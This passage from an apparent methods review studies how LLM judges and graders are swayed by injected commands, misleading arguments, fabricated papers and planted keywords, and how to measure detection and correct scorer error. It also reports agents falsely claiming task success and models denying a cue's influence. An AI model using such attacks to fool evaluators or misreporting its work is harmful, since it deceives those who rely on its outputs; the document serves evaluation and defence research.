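| Fine-tuned detectors, reply only | 79% | 86–87% |
| Fine-tuned detectors, message and reply | 82–83% | 89–91% |

"Untrained" here means that the judge had no training on this task and just answered a question about each reply. The fine-tuned detectors are much smaller language models trained on about 5,000 labelled examples.

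A different threshold would hardly help the untrained judges. If their scores follow normal curves of equal width, $d'$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$, which is about 0.61 for GPT-5.4 mini. The best accuracy any threshold could achieve on a balanced test would then be 62%, and GPT-5.4 mini already achieved 61.5%. It made errors because it could not distinguish the two kinds of push, at least with the question and information it had.

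Part of the fine-tuned detectors' advantage comes from learning what the labellers counted as exploitation. A judge with a slightly different definition would score lower even if its definition were reasonable. The researchers also scored the two commercial judges only on replies from assistants that had not been told to hide their goal. Both judges are small versions within their families, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would perform.

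The fine-tuned detectors also missed manipulation, most often when it targeted vulnerable customers. On replies from open-weight models, one of the best detectors missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes when customers had said they were short of money, and 10.4% when they had said money was not an issue. On replies from commercial models, the figures were 30.4% and 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happens because sympathetic and exploitative replies to a worried customer both mention the worry, and so share most of their words.

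The detectors did worse on a difficulty that was missing from their training data. Detectors trained on three of the four difficulties and tested on the fourth had an AUROC of 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four.

### Context and model size

Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B labelled the replies. Both are older than GPT-5.4 mini, but their labels closely matched human judgment. They were told which option the company wanted to sell, and they checked each sentence separately for use of the customer's situation. Two people labelled 300 replies and agreed on 252. On those 252, the models' shared label matched the people's 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89 for exploitation.

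This suggests that knowing the goal and examining one sentence at a time matter more than having a newer model. But the comparison makes the labelling models look better than they are, because it excludes replies on which they disagreed with each other and replies on which the people disagreed. Over the full collection, the two models' chance-corrected agreement on exploitation was only 0.60. The labelling models also both knew the goal and checked each sentence separately, so the result can't show which helped more.

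In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and kept the reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases this changed whether the reply was exploitative. For example, a reply containing "since money is tight" can't pressure a customer who has just said it isn't. On these cases, a detector that read only the reply performed at chance, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96% of the time. The cases are artificial, and the labelling models rated only 14% of the swapped conversations as natural. In the ordinary test, including the customer's message raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

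Telling the judge what to look for also helps. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had two small models write replies containing ten kinds of covert influence, such as invented consensus, emotional pressure and undisclosed advertising. Other models judged the replies in three ways: with a description of the relevant kind, with definitions of all ten, or with only a general question about manipulation. The table adds a $d'$ for each pair of error rates. These are approximate because the rates are averages over ten quite different kinds of influence.

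| Judge | What it was looking for | Missed | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The relevant kind | 12% | 10% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Any of ten defined kinds | 9% | 29% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Manipulation in general | 20% | 19% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | The relevant kind | 18% | 11% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Any of ten defined kinds | 18% | 21% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Manipulation in general | 27% | 10% | 1.9 |
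| o3 | The relevant kind | 22% | 10% | 2.1 |
| o3 | Any of ten defined kinds | 33% | 13% | 1.6 |
| o3 | Manipulation in general | 52% | 3% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The relevant kind | 7% | 15% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Manipulation in general | 2% | 66% | 1.6 |

Every judge performed best when the prompt specified exactly what to look for. The list of ten definitions mostly made the judges more likely to flag a reply, and $d'$ rose only for GPT-4.1.

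With the general question, o3 missed 52% of the manipulative replies and Claude Opus 4 missed 2%, but their $d'$ values were close. The two models differed mainly in how readily they flagged replies as manipulative, so ranking them by recall alone would have made Claude Opus 4 look far better than it was. GPT-5.4 missed more than the older GPT-4.1 but raised fewer false alarms. Srivastav and colleagues point out that some of the false alarms may have been correct, because a reply could contain a kind of influence that its label didn't cover.

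More context does not always help, because a judge may fail to use it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise when AI agents wrongly reported success. On one benchmark, none of the five judge models exceeded an AUROC of 65%, even when given the complete task specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.2% with the specification and at best 64.0% without it. The judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the task.

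A stronger model can still reduce the number of misses. In *FACTWASH* (2026), the judge compared a source with a note that an AI system had saved from it, and decided whether the note would mislead a later reader. On one set of real notes, the judge missed 14 of the 20 that a human had marked as misleading, though nearly all its flags were correct. Its explanations show that it checked whether the main claim had survived but overlooked that a rumour was now stated as fact. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge reduced the misses but did not eliminate them.

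On this evidence, telling the judge exactly what to look for improves detection more consistently than moving to a newer model. None of these studies varied the instructions and the model independently across a wide range of model sizes, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### Fabricated papers that reviewers doubted and accepted

A judge can also notice a problem and approve the work anyway. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write research papers with invented results, which o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 then reviewed. The papers relied on misleading presentation, such as exaggerated improvements over earlier methods, comparisons chosen to favour the new method, or a proof with a hidden gap. They contained no commands to the reviewing models.

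The researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two thresholds for the average score that counted as acceptance. They chose the stricter one to match the conference's 32% acceptance rate. The looser one was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance.

| Presentation of the fabricated paper | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
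|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| All five methods together | 52% | 69% | 52% |
| Polished writing | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| Selective comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |

Fabricated papers that claimed exaggerated improvements passed the stricter threshold about twice as often as real submissions. Papers that combined all five methods made reviewers more suspicious, but about half still passed.

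When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave the paper an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the presentation. For o4-mini the share was at least 50%, and 100% for three of the six kinds of paper. But o4-mini raised concerns about fewer than 9% of papers in any group, so its percentages are based on few cases. A developer who counted only the concerns would have overestimated how much protection these reviewers provided.

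Jiang, Feng and colleagues then tested two remedies on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. One added a fabrication check to the review. The share of papers that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Half the papers were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. Even so, the increase in both rates suggests that the reviewers' concerns had little influence on their scores.

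The other remedy dropped the review and asked the model only whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material.

| Model and task | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review with a check | 82% | 45% | 67% |
| o3, check only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review with a check | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review with a check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
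| GPT-4.1, check only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, and with 100 papers only o3's 67% is clearly better than that. In the check-only condition, which dropped the review, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. Its $d'$ is about 1.0 in both conditions, so dropping the review made it flag more papers but did not make it better at distinguishing fabricated papers from real ones. In the same check-only condition, o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones.

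These reviewers are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But a fabricated paper may show no sign that its experiments never took place, and then a stronger model would miss it too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues on flaws hidden in AI-written research. Auditors with only the manuscript reached 53.7% accuracy, and auditors who also had records of how the AI system did the work reached 81.5%.

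### Planted keywords that a filter left in place

Recall also depends on how the judge understands the word "attack". *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, published in July 2026, tested two open-weight models that rated how well passages answered search queries. The researchers planted either a command or the query's words in each passage, in eight languages.

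In English, commands caused more over-generous ratings than planted query words did. Commands raised the rate of such ratings from 22% to 69% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 54% for Qwen3-32B, while query words raised it to 27% and 38%, respectively. Query words make an irrelevant passage look relevant without making an argument.

The researchers then added PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model finds and removes injected text before judging. It removed commands in any language, and over-generous ratings on the English attacks fell to 25% for GPT-OSS-20B and 30% for Qwen3-32B. But it usually left planted query words in place because the models didn't classify them as an injection, since a search phrase looks normal in a passage about the same subject.

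When the researchers told the filter to look for planted queries as well, it removed nearly all the exact copies. Reworded queries often got through, as did irrelevant text written to resemble a natural passage. Even with the filter running, this irrelevant text led Qwen3-32B to rate too generously up to 35% of the time. The filter also sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text in passages that contained no clear injection, so it may have caused some of the remaining rating errors.

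## Comparing both attacks in one experiment

A fair comparison tests the same judge on the same material with each attack. In the closest published test, which used product recommendations, misleading claims made Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommend a product far more often, while a hidden command made it recommend the product less. Both attacks made GPT models recommend the product more often. The test had no honest argument for comparison and no right answer, so this section also describes an experiment that includes both.

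### One altered review among 40

In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) had seven models act as shopping assistants for wireless earbuds. Each model received 40 Korean documents, mostly blog reviews, and named its top two products. The target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, which has good specifications but is not well known. Paeng altered one of the four documents about it.

The persuasion version added an emotional story, signs that the review was up to date, and a self-declared expert's claim that the product was number one. The command version added an order to recommend the product, repeated in three places, which made the document about 10% longer. A combined version used the command, the persuasion and a sensational opening, and was about three times the original length. The table shows how often four of the models put the target product in their top two.

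| Model | Trials per version | Unaltered | Persuasion | Command | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

Persuasion clearly worked on Sonnet and Haiku. Opus's rate rose from 27 of 50 trials to 33, but that rise could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −7 to +31 percentage points). The command reduced Opus's rate by 46 points and Sonnet's by 18, and had no clear effect on Haiku's.

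The other three models, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4, all moved towards the target. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 24% to 50% with persuasion and to 82% with the command. However, Paeng tested the command on these models only in a document expanded to three times its original length, so the extra material may explain part of the rise. GPT-5.4 had mostly resisted a command in the peer-review experiment, so resistance in one task may not carry over to another.

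The two larger Claude models might have penalised the target product for the command or just ignored the altered review. As a control, Paeng replaced that review with one of a brand outside the study. Sonnet then recommended the target in 8% of trials, the same rate as with the command, so ignoring the review would fully explain its result. Opus recommended it in 28% of trials, compared with 8% with the command. Opus therefore seems to have counted the command against the product, even though the other three documents about it were unaltered.

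Two further controls support this reading. Tripling the review's length with genuine material about the target slightly raised the rates, so length did not cause the fall. A command placed in a review of Apple's earbuds did not significantly change how often Opus recommended the Edifier product, so the command did not make Opus discount the whole collection.

None of the Claude models refused to answer. They filled the top two places with better-known products and didn't mention the command, but the required answer format had no field for a warning, so their silence doesn't show that they missed it. In a follow-up, Paeng made Opus and Sonnet check for injections before recommending anything. Both detected the injection in every trial, and in 96% of trials they promised to ignore it and treat the product fairly. Yet Opus recommended the product in only 4% of trials, and Sonnet never did. Opus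 recommended it in 72% of trials when the documents were clean, though the request for step-by-step reasoning was somewhat different. Detecting the injection therefore didn't stop it from affecting the recommendations. A seller could exploit this by planting a command in a review of a rival's product.

Attacks can also backfire on models other than Claude, and when they aren't commands. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested cues that favoured one answer. On a set of questions about social bias, 73% of the significant effects on GPT-5.2 with reasoning off went against the cue. In 75% of the trials that backfired, the model later identified the cue but denied that it had affected the answer. Researchers therefore can't rely on asking a judge whether an attack influenced it.

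### Limits of the earbud study

The study has one author and covers one product type in one language. Paeng suggests that safety training caused the Claude models to demote the product, but the experiment can't test this. The Claude and GPT models differ in many ways besides safety training, and the three Claude models also differ in size. A test would need copies of one model that differed only in their training.

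Paeng repeated the combined attack with Apple and Samsung earbuds as targets. Opus's recommendation rate fell by 34 percentage points for Apple and 14 for Samsung, but the Samsung drop could be due to chance, as could both of Sonnet's results. The result for the command alone has not been replicated on another brand.

All 50 trials in each condition also used the same altered review. They show how consistently a model responded to that text, but not whether it would respond the same way to a different command or a different persuasive review.

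There was also no right answer, so a rise from 26% to 70% is evidence of influence but not of error. An honest, enthusiastic review might have had the same effect, but Paeng didn't test one.

### The stronger attack depends on the model

Two other experiments compared commands and persuasion on the same material. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI customers chose between businesses whose descriptions were honest, contained an injected command, or used invented awards, invented popularity or scare stories about competitors. The commands and persuasion had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models paid more to businesses that used some kinds of persuasion, but commands had a larger effect, and the businesses that used them often received all the payments.

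In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten equally qualified applicants. They added one sentence to a résumé, either praising the applicant or ordering the model to rank the applicant first. On GPT-4o mini, praise improved the applicant's rank in 7.4% of rounds, and the command did so in 59.7%. On DeepSeek-V3.2, praise improved it in 86.2% of rounds and the command in 85.4%.

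The gap between praise and the command also depended on the other applicants. When half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five, praise raised a less experienced applicant's rank in 41.0% of DeepSeek's rounds, and the command did so in 93.2%.

These results count against a general rule that persuasion is the stronger attack. They are weaker evidence about misleading arguments, because a sentence of praise contains no reasoning for the judge to assess. Most of the susceptible models are also old or small. The pattern of arguments succeeding where commands fail seems specific to models that have already learned to resist commands.

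### Five versions of each item

A better experiment would start with items whose correct verdicts the researchers know, such as mathematics solutions with deliberate errors. The judge would see five versions of each solution. The examples below use the student who expanded 3(x − 2) as 3x − 2.

| Version | Added text | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, shown at least twice | None | How often the verdict changes by itself |
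| Neutral filler | A restatement of the question | The effect of extra text |
| Direct command | An order to give full marks | Resistance to commands and detection of them |
| Honest argument | A true account of the steps, which doesn't justify a higher grade | The effect of any explanation, and false alarms |
| Misleading argument | A false reason why the 3 applies only to x | Resistance to misleading arguments and detection of them |

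The four additions should have the same length and position. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control when testing whether persuasion changes how AI agents carry out later, unrelated tasks. Some agents first had a persuasive conversation, others had a neutral one of matching length and structure, and a third group had no conversation. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of having more text to read.

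Evidence is mixed on whether an answer's length affects how judges rate it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges that compared pairs of answers and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (at most about 0.01). However, all the judges attacked with BITE gave longer answers higher scores. Including filler in the experiment lets researchers measure the effect of length on their own judge.

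The experiment needs the honest argument because any plausible explanation can influence a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models judged answers to questions about images. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification, and 29.9% with a justification that used persuasion techniques. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter. Without the plain justification for comparison, the whole drop in rejections would have looked like an effect of the persuasion techniques.

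The justifications also reduced the share of correct answers that the judges rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%. On average, the judges became more lenient without becoming clearly better or worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers can only detect this pattern if they also test correct solutions, which should come with sound explanations.

The plain justifications in that experiment still defended wrong answers. An honest argument has to be true and must not support an undeserved grade, so people should check every argument before the test. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) reports that an earlier attack changed 56.6% of the correct decisions made by Jev, the model that returns only structured answers. But most of the successful texts added new facts about the case, which could have made the new decision correct. Only 10.9% of the decisions changed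 without such additions or other violations. Mathematics problems mostly avoid this issue because an argument can't make a wrong answer such as 14/3 correct.

Researchers should also confirm that the judge received the added text. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), an attack success rate on a small Llama model fell from 62.8% to 0% after the researchers fixed errors in delivering and scoring the attacks. Saving the exact input for every call makes delivery easy to check.

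### Separate calls for the verdict and the flag

Each version needs two calls to the judge. One uses the normal grading instructions and asks only for a grade. The other starts a new conversation with the same text and asks whether any of it is meant to win a grade that the work doesn't deserve. Asking both questions together could make the judge more suspicious while it grades, and the experiment would then no longer measure how it normally grades.

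The flag question must be the same for all versions and cover both commands and misleading arguments. If it covered only prompt injection, a judge could correctly answer no when shown a misleading argument, and the researchers would wrongly count that as a miss.

This procedure measures what the judge can detect when asked. If a system relies on unprompted warnings, which were rare in the Wharton study, its developer would need to measure those separately.

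### The repeat-flip rate

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models compared closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict, but the instability was concentrated in a few questions. The rate was zero for about 30% of the questions and above 20% for 28%. Researchers should therefore repeat every unaltered item, because repeating only a small sample could easily miss the unstable ones.

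Yagubyan measures how often a verdict differs from the majority, whereas the repeat-flip rate here measures how often two runs differ from each other. These rates can differ a lot. If a share $f$ of the verdicts on an item is in the minority, two runs disagree with probability $2f(1-f)$, so a 10% minority share gives an 18% chance of disagreement.

A judge can have a low repeat-flip rate and still be inaccurate. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave very consistent verdicts but strongly favoured one position when comparing two answers. A test that uses pairs should therefore present both orders equally often in every version.

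### Equal search effort

An attacker who tries 50 misleading arguments and one command will probably find that arguments work better. Both attacks should therefore get the same number of attempts, the same model to write them and the same feedback from the judge. A single fixed command is not enough, because its wording can greatly change the result, as Li, Xiong and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Flash.

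Wang and colleagues compare the two attacks on unequal terms. They searched for arguments that add no facts, using up to 100 queries per item, and changed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions. They contrast this with a 1.8% success rate for commands, but that figure comes from a separate study with a different method and definition of success. A fixed one-sentence opinion, which took a single query, changed 17.1% of decisions. Arguments may well be more effective than commands against Jev, but the gap between 34.7% and 1.8% probably overstates the difference.

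Results also depend on which model writes the attacks. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger model on a subset of items, the share of decisions changed without new facts rose from 34% to 58%. Using a stronger model to write one attack than the other would bias the comparison, even with equal numbers of attempts.

More attempts also make a lucky result more likely. If every verdict had a 4% chance of changing at random, a useless text would have about a 64% chance of appearing to work at least once in 25 attempts. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best text during the search and then counting only the verdict from a new run. Wang and colleagues reran their 75 successful attacks on Jev five times each, and 72 worked every time.

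Researchers can also report each attack's success rate after 1, 10 and 50 attempts. If one attack works better at first and the other works better after many attempts, which one is more effective depends on how persistent a real attacker would be.

### A worked example with 200 wrong solutions

Suppose a grader correctly fails 200 wrong solutions on the first run. A verdict has moved if the grader passes the solution on a later run. When it grades the unaltered solutions again, it passes 8 of them, so the repeat-flip rate is 4%. It also flags 30 of the 200 honest arguments as manipulation, a false-positive rate of 15%. This invented example omits the results for filler.

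The two attacks produce these counts:

| Outcome | Direct command | Misleading argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moved and unflagged | 1 | 42 |
| Moved but flagged | 3 | 8 |
| Not moved, flagged | 187 | 72 |
| Not moved, unflagged | 9 | 78 |
| **Total** | **200** | **200** |

The main rates follow directly from the counts:

| Measure | Direct command | Misleading argument |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 190/200 = 95% | 80/200 = 40% |
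| Miss rate | 10/200 = 5% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Attack success rate | 4/200 = 2% | 50/200 = 25% |
| Success rate minus repeat-flip rate | −2 points | +21 points |
| Moved and unflagged | 1/200 = 0.5% | 42/200 = 21% |

The command changed fewer verdicts than judging the unaltered solutions again did, so there is no evidence that it worked. The misleading argument changed far more verdicts than repetition can explain.

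The precision of the flags again depends on how common misleading arguments are. If half the arguments students submit are misleading, 73% of flags are correct (80 of every 110). If only one in ten is misleading, 23% are correct (80 of every 350).

The moved-and-unflagged rate is the most important figure for someone who relies on the grades, because it counts the wrong grades that nobody has a reason to check. Recall alone overstates the harm from the misleading argument, since 78 of the 120 missed arguments did not change the grade. The attack success rate includes 8 cases that the flag would have sent to a teacher. The moved-and-unflagged rate excludes both groups, but it assumes that a teacher reviews every flagged solution.

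Researchers can't calculate this rate from recall and attack success alone. If 50 arguments changed the grader's verdict and the grader flagged 80 arguments in total, the number that changed the verdict without being flagged could be anywhere from 0, if the grader flagged all 50, to 50, if it flagged none of them. Researchers therefore need to record the verdict and the flag together for each solution.

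*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a similar combined rate for three small injection detectors placed in front of other models. Between 23% and 42% of all attacks got past the detector and worked on the model behind it. Attacks the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. In the invented example, by contrast, the misleading argument changed 35% of verdicts when the grader missed it and 10% when the grader flagged it. This difference could arise because the grader is also the detector, so an argument that fools it in one job is more likely to fool it in the other.

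Li and colleagues use another combined measure, the gate-bypass rate. It counts verdicts that an attack made more lenient while the judge still reported a confidence of at least 0.7. It suits systems that send low-confidence verdicts to a human, while the moved-and-unflagged rate suits systems that send flagged texts to a human.

Some verdicts would also change on a second run without an attack. If the grader flags almost no unaltered solutions, about 8 of the 200 verdicts would change without being flagged. The misleading argument therefore adds about 34 such cases, or 17 percentage points. Verdicts that move against the attacker, like Opus's demotion of the earbuds, still need to be counted separately.

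### Paired analysis

Each solution appears in every version, so researchers can compare the results solution by solution. Only the solutions with different outcomes under the two attacks provide evidence of a difference. If $b$ solutions have the outcome only under the misleading argument, $c$ have it only under the command, and $n$ is the total, the difference and its standard error are

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

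Suppose the one solution that the command moved without a flag is not among the 42 that the argument moved without a flag. Then $b$ is 42, $c$ is 1 and the difference is 20.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 26. If the attacks were equally effective, the 43 differing solutions should split about evenly, and a 42-to-1 split would be extremely unlikely. This comparison is called McNemar's test, or a sign test when it uses exact probabilities.

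The same method can compare each attack with the unaltered repeats. In this experiment, 4 solutions moved with the command and 8 moved when repeated unaltered. If 2 solutions moved in both cases, then 2 moved only with the command and 6 only on repetition. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time, so these results can't show whether the command made the grader stricter.

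The sample size is the number of solutions, not the number of runs. Grading one solution 50 times gives a precise result for that solution but little information about others. If researchers write several arguments for each solution, they should average the results within each solution or use a method that accounts for the grouping. When another model decides whether an attack succeeded, researchers also need to correct its errors before this analysis.

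### How many solutions the test needs

Suppose researchers want to distinguish a recall of 0.95 from a recall of 0.85, using a different set of solutions for each attack. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.95(0.05) + 0.85(0.15)]}{(0.95 - 0.85)^2} \approx 137$$

Using the same solutions for both attacks may reduce this number. Let $\psi$ be the share of solutions that the judge flags under only one attack, and let $\delta$ be the difference in recall. The number of solutions needed is then

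$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the judge misses the argument in every solution where it misses the command, $\psi$ is 0.10 and about 76 solutions are enough. If its misses under the two attacks are independent, $\psi$ is 0.185 and the test needs about 143 solutions. Pairing therefore helps most when the judge tends to miss both attacks in the same solutions. A small pilot can estimate $\psi$.

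The 200 solutions in the example are more than enough to detect the large gap in recall, but detecting small effects takes much larger samples. Distinguishing an attack success rate of 6% from a repeat-flip rate of 4% would take about 1,860 solutions per group, by the formula for separate groups. Detecting the rise in Opus's earbud recommendations from 54% to 66%, if real, would take about 258 trials per version, and Paeng ran 50.

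If an attack produces no moved and unflagged verdicts among 200 solutions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, using the common approximation of $3/n$ for the upper 95% limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 solutions with no such verdicts.

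## Checking the model that scores the results

If a scoring model misses many successful arguments but few successful commands, persuasion will look weaker than it is and the gap between the two attacks will look too small. To correct for this, researchers need to know the scoring model's error rates for each kind of attack, which requires people to check a sample of its verdicts.

A scoring model's recall is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, notes that almost all published success rates for jailbreaks and prompt injection come from automated scorers, which researchers rarely check. Evidence on their errors comes mainly from jailbreaks, where an attack succeeds if the target model gives a harmful answer. Nobody seems to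 have measured these errors for attacks that persuade graders, but the same calculations apply.

### One set of answers, four success rates

Gao tested four scorers on 596 answers that three people had each labelled as harmful or harmless, and used the majority label as the truth. About 270 of the answers, or 45%, were harmful. One scorer was a classifier trained for this task by the developers of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The other three were small general models with a short rubric. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gao's figures.

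| Scoring model | Precision | Recall | Apparent success rate | Apparent rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The classifier flagged too many answers and the general models flagged too few, so the success rate for the same 596 answers ranged from 3% to 53% depending on which model scored them. Gao didn't tune the general models' prompts, and larger models might do much better. The data came from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier, which may have given the classifier an advantage.

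Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the scorer's precision. This works well for the classifier, whose 53% falls to 44%, close to the true 45%, but it doesn't help with Qwen 2.5 7B. The reported rate is the share of all answers that the scorer flagged as successes, and precision is the share of those flags that were right. Their product is therefore the share of all answers that the scorer rightly flagged, which equals the true success rate multiplied by recall. As Gao also points out, the correction removes false successes but doesn't add back the ones the scorer missed.

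### Accuracy on confusing answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. The attacks ranged from asking directly for something harmful to automated searches that revise a prompt until the model complies. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and those rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

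Another scorer, StrongREJECT, had already flagged all of these answers as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

The researchers then drew a set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, and ran four other scorers on it. On average these did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy changed with each of the three things the researchers varied:

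- **Target model.** On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for answers from Gemma 27B.
- **Attack.** On Llama's answers, a scorer called JailJudge had an AUROC between 48% and 64% depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have made it reliable.
- **Topic.** Keeping only the 41 requests (of 100) that were easiest to score raised average accuracy to 70%. The researchers chose those requests using the same labels, so some of that gain is probably luck.

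Gao found the same HarmBench classifier 90% accurate. Part of the difference comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their answers. One scorer had already wrongly marked every harmless answer in their set as harmful, and the set left out the obvious refusals that almost any scorer gets right. Their result therefore describes performance on confusing answers rather than on all answers. It also doesn't show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it had marked harmless.

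Schwinn and colleagues also multiplied success rates by precision, which in one comparison moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. Researchers normally count it as successful if the scorer flags any of the answers, so it has many chances to trigger a false alarm. A search for persuasive arguments would benefit in the same way if a fallible model scored every attempt.

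### The full correction

To restore the missed successes, researchers need the scorer's recall as well. Let $\pi$ be the true success rate, $r$ the scorer's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The observed success rate $o$ has two parts, the real successes that the scorer caught and the failures that it wrongly counted:

$$o = r\pi + f(1 - \pi)$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $o - f = \pi(r - f)$, and so

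$$\pi = \frac{o - f}{r - f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose an experiment finds that misleading arguments succeed 20% of the time and direct commands 5% of the time. The scoring model's false-positive rate is 2% for both, but its recall is 60% for arguments and 95% for commands. The corrected rates are

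$$\frac{0.20 - 0.02}{0.60 - 0.02} \approx 0.31 \qquad \frac{0.05 - 0.02}{0.95 - 0.02} \approx 0.03$$

| | Misleading argument | Direct command | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Observed rate × precision | 19% | 3% | 16 points |
| Fully corrected rate | 31% | 3% | 28 points |

Correcting for precision gives almost exactly the right figure for the command, because the scorer misses few successful commands, but the corrected figure for the argument is 12 points too low. A study that corrected only for precision would report about half the true gap.

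The full correction doesn't always widen the gap this much. If the scorer also had a 10% false-positive rate on arguments, perhaps because it scored polite acknowledgement as agreement, the corrected persuasion rate would be 20% and the gap would be 17 points.

Recall and the false-positive rate are themselves estimates. If people label $m_1$ successful attacks and $m_0$ failed ones to measure them, and the experiment has $n$ attempts, Lee and colleagues' approximate variance for the corrected rate is

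$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2 r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 1,000 attempts per attack and 100 human-labelled examples of each kind, the 95% interval is about 24% to 38% for the argument and 0% to 6% for the command. If the two sets of estimates are independent, the gap is between about 20 and 36 points. More attempts wouldn't narrow these intervals much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled examples.

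### When the formula breaks down

The formula works only if the scorer flags successes more often than failures. If $r$ equals $f$, its verdicts contain no information about the success rate, and the formula divides by zero. If $r$ is only slightly larger, small errors in the measured rates have large effects on the corrected rate. With a recall of 10%, a false-positive rate of 2% and an observed rate of 5%, the corrected rate is 38%. Changing the false-positive rate to 3% reduces the corrected rate to 29%.

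The formula gives a negative result if the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often different reviewers made similar comments, set such results to zero. This is reasonable when the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. A result far below zero suggests that the estimated false-positive rate doesn't apply to the data.

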